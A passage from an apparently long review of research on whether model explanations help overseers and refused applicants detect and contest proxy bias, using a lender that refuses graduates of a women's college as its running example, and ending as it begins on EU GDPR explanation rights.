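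*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people who saw a system's outcomes instead of its reasons. In the experiment, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers saw a dashboard of how a job-matching system treated different groups. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group, whether or not they understood the measures well. The task is too different from those in the other experiments for a direct comparison. None of these recent studies observed professional auditors examining a real system, so how well auditors would do remains uncertain.

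### Absurd reasons and plausible ones

The successes and failures differ mainly in whether the reader objects to the named factor. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume in their theory that a person trusts a model if its explanation has high enough fidelity, includes the features they want and leaves out the features they object to. Their experimental results fit this assumption well. A person who decides this way will reject a model that relies on snow but accept one that relies on a proxy they don't object to.

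Suppose the wolf photographs had all been taken in winter, but without snow, and the classifier had learned to recognise thick winter coats. It would fail on wolves in summer, making it about as unreliable as the classifier that relied on snow. A heat map highlighting the fur would be as accurate as the one that highlighted the snow, but the students would probably have approved, because fur is a sensible thing to look at.

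Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that expertise does not solve this problem. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject models. One task was to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays. Each explanation consisted of a heat map and a fidelity score for similar cases. The researchers made up both, so a medically sensible heat map could come with a very high score, such as 0.95, or a very low one, such as 0.05.

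The doctors rated models from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). When fidelity was high, a heat map that matched medical knowledge raised their ratings by 1.81 points on average over one that did not. When fidelity was low, meaning that the explanation hardly matched the model, it still raised them by 1.11 points. Higher fidelity had a much smaller effect. It raised ratings by 0.82 points for heat maps that matched medical knowledge and by 0.11 for the others, and neither increase was statistically significant.

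Han and colleagues also conclude that people without medical knowledge rely on fidelity instead. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about doctors. Some students said they relied on fidelity, but on the X-rays higher fidelity raised their ratings by only 0.32 and 0.09 points, which could be chance. The result for doctors implies that the knowledge that lets them reject an absurd explanation also makes a plausible one more persuasive, whether or not it is accurate.

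At the lender, "college attended" is a plausible reason of this kind, and an approver's knowledge of lending could make it more persuasive.

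## Whether explanations help people correct a biased model case by case

Once a system is in use, the person deciding cases is the last overseer who can correct its advice before it affects anyone. At the lender, a loan officer would have to overturn 100 of the model's 200 refusals to raise the acceptance ratio from 0.60 to the four-fifths threshold. An explanation might help the officer see which refusals to doubt, but it might also give the officer a reason to accept them.

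### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose the officer decides on each file alone, then sees the model's advice and decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme of this kind, taken from Schemmer and colleagues. The scheme counts only the cases in which the first decision differs from the advice, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the model or already agreed with it.

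| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified: the officer keeps a right decision |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Unjustified change (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified change |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Unjustified: the officer keeps a wrong decision |

Two ratios summarise these outcomes:

- relative self-reliance = right decisions kept ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice;
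- relative AI reliance = wrong decisions changed ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice.

Both measures equal 1 for someone who always knows whether to believe the model or themselves. Two are useful because a single number can leave out a lot. Suppose that, out of 100 files, the officer and the model are both right on 50 and both wrong on 5, the officer alone is right on 20, and the model alone is right on 25. Suppose also that an explanation makes the officer follow the model more often.

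| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions kept against wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Wrong decisions changed on right advice | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 78% |

Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. The explanation makes the officer more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In both columns, the officer switches 20 percentage points more often on right advice than on wrong advice.

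von Felten and colleagues applied the scheme to 46 people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with a model's help. When the model's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants were worse at judging when to rely on it. The study is small, but it suggests that bias in the advice itself makes appropriate reliance harder.

Many experiments don't ask people for their own decision before showing them the model's advice. They count how often people accept wrong advice, which includes mistakes people would have made alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) finds that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways, so results are hard to compare.

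All these measures also need a correct answer for each case, and biased records can supply a wrong one. At the lender with skewed records, a woman who paid on time may be recorded as having paid late. If an officer overturned the refusal of someone like her, the change would count as unjustified.

### Loan advice that was biased through gender or through college

Goyal and colleagues ran the most direct test of confounded explanations in this setting. They recruited 369 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform and kept the 350 who failed at most one attention check. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants would repay on time, answered questions about the model's fairness, read a disclosure and then judged ten more applicants.

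Each profile showed five real details of the loan and borrower, such as loan amount and occupation, plus either a gender or a university. All participants saw the model's prediction, and 206 of them also saw a bar chart of how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The other 144 saw no chart.

In each round the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, which gives an acceptance ratio of 0.67. A participant could have raised it to 1 by approving one more woman and changing nothing else. The researchers did not mention fairness until after the first round.

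The charts were accurate because the models were simple enough for the contributions to be read directly from their weights. But the researchers had generated each applicant's gender from the repayment record, and the university from the gender. The university predicted late payment only because it carried information about gender, so a chart that showed a contribution from the university was a confounded explanation.

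The table shows the estimated changes. A lower fairness rating means participants thought the model was less fair. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Comparison | Bias through | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Acceptance ratio | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, first round | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.04* |
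| Explanations against none, first round | College | +0.11 | −0.10* | +0.02* |
| After disclosure of the bias, no explanations | Gender | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| After disclosure of the bias, no explanations | College | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| After disclosure of the bias and the link to gender, no explanations | College | −0.42* | +0.06 | −0.02* |
| After disclosure of the bias, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
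| After disclosure of the bias, with explanations | College | −0.43* | +0.10* | −0.02* |
| After disclosure of the bias and the link to gender, with explanations | College | −0.66* | +0.16* | −0.02* |

In the first round, participants who saw that the model used gender rated it almost a point less fair than participants without charts did. Those who saw that it used university did not notice the bias. The charts made decisions less equal in both versions, lowering women's acceptance rate by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 when it used university, with no significant change for men. With five women in a round, a drop of 7 points means about one fewer woman accepted for every three participants.

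Noticing a bias did not protect people from following it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them, and participants' written comments support this. Without charts, participants judged the colleges for themselves. One called a coeducational college not particularly prestigious, although the model counted it in the applicant's favour. With charts, they tended to adopt the model's rating. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Jacovi and colleagues had warned that readers supply a cause when an explanation leaves it out, and these participants supplied the quality of the college.

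In the first round, participants who had trusted AI more in general before the experiment made less equal decisions in both versions. They also rated the model that used college as fairer, but trust made no significant difference to ratings of the model that used gender.

### Why accuracy rose while decisions became less equal

Explanations raised measured accuracy by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the college version. An employer looking only at these figures would conclude that the charts had helped.

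The gain depends on how the researchers defined a right answer. The real borrowers had repayment records, but their genders and universities were invented, so nobody could say whether "the same borrower, but a woman" would have repaid. Goyal and colleagues estimated it instead:

P(repaid | details, gender) ∝ P(repaid | gender) × P(repaid | details) / P(repaid)

They had set the first term on the right at 60% for men and 40% for women, to imitate biased historical data. Suppose half of all loans are repaid on time and an applicant's other details suggest an even chance. The formula then gives a 60% chance of repayment for a man and 40% for a woman. Accepting the model's refusal of the woman therefore counts as right 60% of the time, and overturning it 40% of the time. Without the gender term, either choice would count as right 50% of the time.

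Participants therefore scored as more accurate when they agreed with the bias that the researchers had planted, so the rise in accuracy is not evidence that they judged applicants better. Any lender that scored its loan officers against skewed records would have the same problem, and nobody would know the size of the error.

### What telling people about the bias changed

Before the second round, every participant read that decision-makers should keep the acceptance ratio above 80% and that the model had failed to do so. Some participants in the college version also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode and race as the example.

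Without explanations, telling participants only that the model was biased had no significant effect on their perceptions or decisions. One participant in the college version suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to detect discrimination from the information on the screen. Participants who were also told about the link between college and gender knew that the model was unfair and rated its fairness 0.42 points lower, but they did not know which predictions to overturn, and the acceptance ratio hardly changed.

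With explanations and both disclosures, people's perceptions and decisions both changed. The fairness rating fell by 0.66 points, women's acceptance rate rose by 10 percentage points, and the acceptance ratio rose by 0.16. Most of this gain only made up for the harm that explanations had done in the first round. Goyal and colleagues compared people who had explanations and both disclosures with people who had neither. The acceptance ratio was only 0.03 higher with the explanations and disclosures, with a standard error of 0.04, so there may have been no improvement.

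It is also uncertain whether the disclosures worked better with explanations than without. The estimates are 0.16 with explanations and 0.06 without, but the group without explanations was smaller, and the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. No group did the second round without a disclosure, so practice and the questions about fairness may account for part of any change.

Participants who accepted that the model was biased did not always act on that belief. Some could not remember which colleges were coeducational. Others deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants also saw applicants one at a time, so someone who wanted to accept more women could not identify the strongest candidates among those refused.

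Both disclosures, the acceptance ratio and the association between a feature and gender, were results of outcome tests. Someone had to run those tests before the explanations could help. A lender that had run them could often fix the model instead of asking its officers to work around it. Goyal and colleagues see disclosures as most useful when a company cannot change the model, for instance because it is rented.

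### Other experiments on explanations and fairness

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) had already found a similar drop in fairness in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, which Goyal and colleagues cite. They studied bidding in rental housing markets, varying how biased the model was and whether it came with explanations. Explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect persisted after the researchers removed both the predictions and the explanations. If that holds outside the laboratory, removing a biased system would not immediately undo its influence on the people who had worked with it.

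Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reason an explanation gives. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. One group saw only the model's recommendation. Another also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model trained on words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband".

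The two models used different words but made the same recommendations for all 14 people. They got six wrong, all in line with stereotypes, labelling three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the explanations, not the recommendations.

Participants' accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. A participant who always followed the model would have scored 57%. But the highlights changed the gender gap in errors. Without them, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors and 21.9% of men professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it.

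This was not because gendered highlights helped people spot mistakes, since participants who saw them overrode the model more often whether it was right or wrong. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points over job-related highlights. Participants rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 with gendered highlights and 3.53 with job-related ones. Those who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override.

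The results for job-related highlights are the most relevant to proxies, because the reasons looked proper, people trusted them, and errors that matched stereotypes became more common. The lender's "college attended" would probably have a similar effect. Still, the experiment only partly tests confounded explanations, because its gendered vocabulary mixed words that obviously refer to gender, such as "wife", with words that merely correlate with it, such as "dance" and "engineering". The results do not show whether "dance" alone would have made people suspicious.

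Explanations that openly revealed the use of gender made decisions less equal in Goyal and colleagues' study but more equal in Schoeffer and colleagues' study. The difference in tasks may explain this. Anyone can read a biography and form an opinion about whether it describes a professor, but few people can tell from an occupation and a loan amount whether a stranger will repay. People with little basis for their own judgement have more reason to rely on the model, even one they consider unfair. The studies also measured fairness differently, one by acceptance rates and the other by error rates, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

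### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

These participants were all members of the public. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians. They gave the clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to rate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw a model's predictions, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making the model rely on a patient's age to diagnose pneumonia. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

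| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they lost by following the biased model, and a difference that small could be chance. Unlike the chart that credits a college, these maps highlighted areas with little bearing on the disease, so a reader could see something wrong. The study therefore tested whether professionals act on a visible fault, and it is discouraging that most of the harm remained.

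### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Experiments on overreliance in general, with no planted bias, show why an accurate reason can do harm. They don't test confounded explanations, but their participants face the same choice as the loan officer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in earlier research. Many studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the model in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow it more, including blind trust, would have looked like an improvement. In one of the paper's examples, people alone detected deceptive reviews 51% of the time and people working with the model 75%, but the model alone did better than both, at 87%.

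They therefore chose tasks that people and models did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The models were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One version of each task showed the model's answer and its confidence, while others added highlighted phrases or a written argument. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

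People with a model's help did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence scores and 88% when the model also highlighted phrases that supported its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects offset each other in the average.

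The book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less. This fits the experiments on approvers, in which people rejected models whose faults they could easily see.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, the researchers themselves wrote an argument for every answer, right or wrong, drawing on a test-preparation book. A well-made argument for a wrong answer is harder to resist than a clumsy one. The researchers also tried showing an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but doubting its advice did not tell them what to decide instead, and their final accuracy did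 not significantly improve.

### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) present the best evidence that explanations can help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a choice about effort. People will often accept the advice without checking the explanation if checking takes as much work as doing the task, but they can be expected to check when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

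In five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. A simulated model recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, the model also drew its path through the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, seeing the path made people accept wrong advice less often. The same path written out as "left, up, right" did not help compared with the recommendation alone, because it was laborious to follow on the maze. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

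These results show that the failures in other experiments do not come from a fixed human tendency to trust machines. But in the maze task, unlike in most decisions, checking the explanation is the same as checking the advice, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made their explanations perfect in this respect. They note that Shapley values and similar methods do not necessarily show users whether a prediction is correct.

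The explanation "Refused because of college attended" is very easy to check. The officer looks at the file, sees that the applicant did attend the college, and perhaps reruns the model with another college to confirm that the decision changes. Even after these checks, the officer knows nothing about whether the applicant would repay or why the college counts against her. A confounded explanation passes the only check that the person deciding the case can perform. A shorter or clearer version would be easier to read but would not give the officer any error to look for.

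### Reviews and language-model explanations

Reviews of this research have not found that explanations reliably help people judge when to rely on a model. In a 2022 meta-analysis cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance and in many studies have made reliance worse. It also notes that explanations may make people more confident and the model seem more useful without improving people's decisions.

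The review by Raees and Papangelis covers research up to the end of 2025. Of 729 search results, only 22 studies met its requirements, which included an objective measure of over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance. The studies tested explanations and many other ways of improving reliance. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and only two used people with expertise in the domain or in AI, so it is hard to say how experienced loan officers or caseworkers would behave. The counts of effects are also not specific to proxies.

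The problem takes a newer form with language models, whose explanations are fluent prose supporting the answer instead of a chart. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 208 crowd workers. Each saw eight factual claims, along with a language model's verdict on each and its degree of certainty. Some participants also got a written justification of the verdict, and others got a written account of why the model was more or less certain. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its answer on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

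A large majority of participants named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Participants who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents. A fluent explanation can therefore draw readers' attention away from the material that would expose a mistake, especially if they already trust the system.

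The study used an open model with 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the researchers lightly edited its explanations. The flaws that led readers to recheck the documents may be rarer or harder to see in stronger models' explanations. The model also wrote its justifications on instruction, after the verdict was fixed, so they may not describe how it reached the verdict. Warren and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct, not whether it was biased against a group, so their results are about overreliance in general.

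In their setting, readers could check a verdict against the documents as well as the model's own reasons. This suggests that a person deciding cases would also need evidence independent of the model's reasons. For the loan officer, that would be reliable repayment figures for graduates of the women's college and for similar borrowers from elsewhere, which no applicant's file contains.

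## Whether people refused by a model can act on the reasons they are given

A refused applicant can use a reason to correct a mistake in the lender's records, contest the decision, or do better next time. The reason "college attended" gives the graduate of the women's college little help with any of these. Her college record is correct, the reason does not mention gender, and she cannot change where she studied.

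*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) imagines a homeowner, Mario, who wants to know why a bank refused him a loan and how he could get one in future. A counterfactual explanation would tell him what would have won approval, such as a certain amount of extra income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that made this kind of explanation popular, points out that it describes only the model and requires no knowledge of causes. It can therefore seem to answer both of Mario's questions without reliably telling him how to get a loan, because changing one thing in the world often changes another.

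### Advice on winning approval next time

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least $100,000. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and savings of $15,000 has a total of $80,000. According to an explanation that treats income and savings as independent, she should raise her income by $20,000.

If she would save 0.3 of each extra unit of income, a smaller raise is enough. With a raise of Δ, her score is

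(50 + Δ) + 2(15 + 0.3Δ) = 80 + 1.6Δ

which reaches 100 when Δ = 12.5. The advice can also ask too little. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and costs her 0.2 of savings for each extra unit of income, a raise of 20 leaves her short.

| Effect of each extra unit of income on savings | Raise she needs | Score after a raise of 12.5 | Score after a raise of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 92.5 | 100 |
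| Adds 0.3 | 12.5 | 100 | 112 |
| Removes 0.2 | 33.3 | 87.5 | 92 |

Researchers call the steps that turn a refusal into an approval "recourse". Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose looking for the cheapest action that wins approval once all its knock-on effects have played out, instead of the nearest set of inputs that the model would accept. They work out the effects in three steps, here with savings equal to 0.3 × income + u, where u covers everything else that affects this person's savings:

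1. Infer u from her present data. It is 15 − 0.3 × 50 = 0.
2. Set her income to the new value, 62.5.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. Her savings become 18.75 and her score 100.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is right, the best action found with it never requires more change than one taken directly from a counterfactual explanation. For 50 refused people in a German credit dataset, the counterfactual advice required on average 39% more change when the lender's model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Changes were measured relative to each feature's range in the data, which is a crude stand-in for effort. One man of 32 could either wait six years or wait one year and ask for $800 less.

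The method requires knowing which features affect which others and by how much, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences two of them. Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known. In the German data they estimated the effects by linear regression, which can mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose applicants with higher incomes have more savings only because well-off families help with both. The applicant who trusts the figure of 0.3 gets her raise of 12.5, but her savings stay at 15, and the lender refuses her again with a score of 92.5. Confounding can therefore make causal advice wrong too, and in this case the simple advice would have worked.

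### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

A loan applicant who moves to another postcode may win approval without becoming more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict "improvement". In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor could get in by taking cough drops but would still be infected.

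They recommend the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the person would repay, x is their present data and γ is the confidence required. Karimi and colleagues put a condition on the model's decision instead. Under the new condition, the method recommends only changes to causes of repayment, so it would not suggest a new postcode that has no effect on repayment.

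König and colleagues compared the approaches on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In the three where people could get accepted with little effort and without improving, both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In one of these, about hiring programmers, both methods told every applicant to polish their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while the researchers' own method recommended a degree or work experience. Following that advice takes more effort, but among people who followed it and would have been accepted by the original model, nearly all were also accepted by other models trained on the same data. Those models were unlikely to accept people who had only polished their profiles. The researchers gave their method the correct causal model, which a real lender would not have.

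Retraining can also undo the benefit of advice that changes a model's decision without changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender's model accepts people from postcodes where at least 90% of borrowers repay. In the north 95% do, and in the south 80%. If 1,000 southerners move north, where there are already 1,000 borrowers, and still repay at 80%, the northern rate falls to 87.5%. The retrained model then refuses everyone in the north, including people who have always lived there.

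*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated this effect with a model that predicted first-year college grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual or causal advice, but did not change among those who had followed improvement advice. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial changes easier to make, so the result shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't indicate how often it fails.

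Advice to improve can also fail, because it assumes that the refusal was right. At the lender with skewed records, graduates of the women's college already repay as reliably as anyone else and have nothing to improve. At the lender whose applicants carried heavy debts, a graduate could become more likely to repay by paying off her debts, but the model uses only her college and would still refuse her. König and colleagues would redesign the model to take such improvements into account, but an applicant cannot redesign it herself.

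### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind both counterfactual explanations and the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit.

People may know which feature to change but not how best to change it. Someone told to raise their income could find a new job or wait for a pay rise. If the model also counts time in the current job, a new job sets that back to zero and may lead to another refusal. Waiting lengthens it, so a smaller rise might be enough.

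Another assumption is that the spread of the data shows which change is smallest. The applicant with a score of 80 could reach 100 by earning 20 more or by saving 10 more. If incomes at the lender typically vary by 40 and savings by 10, the extra income is half the typical variation and the extra savings are all of it, so the software recommends earning more. At a lender where both vary by 40, it would recommend saving more. Neither calculation accounts for which change is easier for her.

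The advice also assumes that following it won't affect other parts of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in the old one to get a loan.

Advice to refused applicants about what to change assumes that the model is stable, that increasing a favourable factor always helps, and that the decision is a yes or no. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates, and the steps that qualify someone for a high-interest loan may not qualify them for a low-interest one. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could base its advice on the rate that brings it the most profit.

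Choosing which change to report can also hide a proxy. Suppose the model deducts 20 points from graduates of the women's college. A graduate with an income of 70 and savings of 15 then scores 80. If she has the same saving habit as the first applicant, she gets the same advice, to raise her income by 12.5. The advice is accurate and she can act on it, but she has to earn 82.5 to get a loan that a graduate of another college would get with her current income and savings. Recourse software normally leaves out features that people cannot change, so its advice would not include her college. Barocas and colleagues warn that people who receive such advice may wrongly believe that the decision depended on things under their control.

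### Why one applicant cannot see a proxy

People contest a decision because they suspect it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They argue that one explanation can't be expected to support both a challenge and recourse, since recourse needs features that people can change, and evidence of discrimination usually involves features they can't.

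Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The discrimination lawsuit that followed depended on the fact that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not affect his work. Behm could supply these further facts, which the explanation left out, because he knew his diagnosis and had reports from earlier jobs.

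The refused graduate knows that her college admits only women, so she may well suspect discrimination. But suppose another lender also gives "college attended" as its reason for refusal, and it refuses graduates of several colleges, including hers. It refuses 100 women and 100 men, and accepts 80% of each gender. The acceptance ratio is 1.00 at that lender and 0.60 at hers, but she could tell them apart only by counting decisions about other people. With a less obvious proxy, such as a postcode, she might not suspect anything.

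Huang and Grote would let refused people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, because unlimited questions could reveal the model itself or other people's data. Such questions would expose a model that used gender directly. But at the college lender, a woman who asked whether she would have been accepted as a man would be told no, and might drop a justified complaint. Even direct discrimination can take many questions to find. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of changes takes three questions for two such traits and 31 for five.

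They also suggest providing case workers to help people choose their questions. A case worker who sees many refusals could notice a pattern that no single applicant can see. If a lender's refusals fell equally on women and men, ten refused clients in a row would all be women only about once in 1,000 times. Because the people who ask for help are not a random sample, such a run would not prove discrimination, but it would be a reason to demand the acceptance rates.

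### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that standard explanations don't give people enough grounds to overturn a decision, even when they reveal something odd. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances of approval. If common sense is right that it should not, the model must be wrong about someone with similar data, but it may still be right about this applicant.

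They propose three stronger kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally well-supported models. If a lender trained 100 models in the same way and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse, at least 30 are wrong about her whichever answer is correct, so a model picked at random from the 100 would have at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The other two are errors in her data and relevant facts the model never considered.

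Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside bias in the data, and their first kind of evidence would not reveal it. Models trained on the same skewed records would probably all refuse graduates of the women's college, and that agreement would make the refusal look sound.

New facts are more likely to help an applicant at the lender whose applicants carried heavy debts. A graduate who owes nothing could show that the reason for her college's poor repayment record does not apply to her. But she would have to know that the reason was debt, and the explanation "college attended" does not mention debt. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in medicine. A model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the prediction is probably wrong for him. He can point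 this out only if he knows why veganism predicts fatigue.

### Whether an explanation makes a refusal feel fair

There is less evidence on how refused people respond to explanations than on how overseers do. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people feel better informed, and those who felt better informed rated decisions as fairer overall. It also cites a finding that explanations narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

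An explanation that raises fairness ratings does not necessarily help someone with grounds to complain. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects that most studies measure the effect on perceived fairness without relating it to people's right to contest. An explanation that makes a biased refusal feel fair could lead fewer people to challenge it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It proposes the hypothesis, not yet confirmed, that people judge fairness mainly by which features they believe a system relies on, and that these beliefs are often incomplete or wrong.

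Telling people about injustice in general may do little to counter the effect. In an experiment with about 400 members of the public, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that a statement that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered fairness ratings for hiring procedures by 0.29 points. The statement accounted for about 1% of the variation in those ratings, and other fairness ratings did not change. The participants already considered hiring unfair, and they were not responding to a refusal they had received.

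Figures about groups may be more useful to applicants than general warnings. In the dashboard experiment described earlier, which included job seekers, most participants could name the group the system treated worst. The experiment did not test whether they would contest a decision because of that disadvantage.

### When a partial reason exposes an error

Defenders of explanations can reply that even a partial reason helps people catch mistakes in their records. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, and she calculates that hers is already below it, she has found an error.

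Applicants can catch an error in their records when the explanation names the wrong field and gives a figure, and when they know the true value. Suppose the applicant with recorded savings of 15 really has 25, so her true score is 100 and the lender should have approved her. "Raise your savings from 15 to 25" would reveal the mistake. "Raise your income by 20" is just as accurate about the model but would not reveal it, and she could work for years toward a raise she doesn't need.

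The model must also use the field named in the explanation. Correcting a field that only a surrogate uses, like the alumnae membership in the earlier example, would not change the decision.

Huang and Grote think it would be simpler to ask applicants to check the data that the lender holds about them. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants rerun the model with corrected values, to see whether the error mattered. Both proposals would help the applicant whose savings were recorded wrongly, but not the woman refused by the lender with skewed records. Her own file is correct, and the errors are in the repayment records of earlier borrowers, which she never sees.

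## What transparency laws require and what they leave out

The graduate whom the college lender refused cannot inspect earlier borrowers' records, but European and American law both entitle her to reasons for the refusal. A lender could meet either law's requirements by giving "college attended" as the reason. Discrimination law mainly determines whether anyone then learns that the model accepts 60% of women and 100% of men. In July 2026, a US federal agency removed an important part of its discrimination rules.

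### A right to the procedure "actually applied"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a loan. They can usually ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

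The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it gave her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

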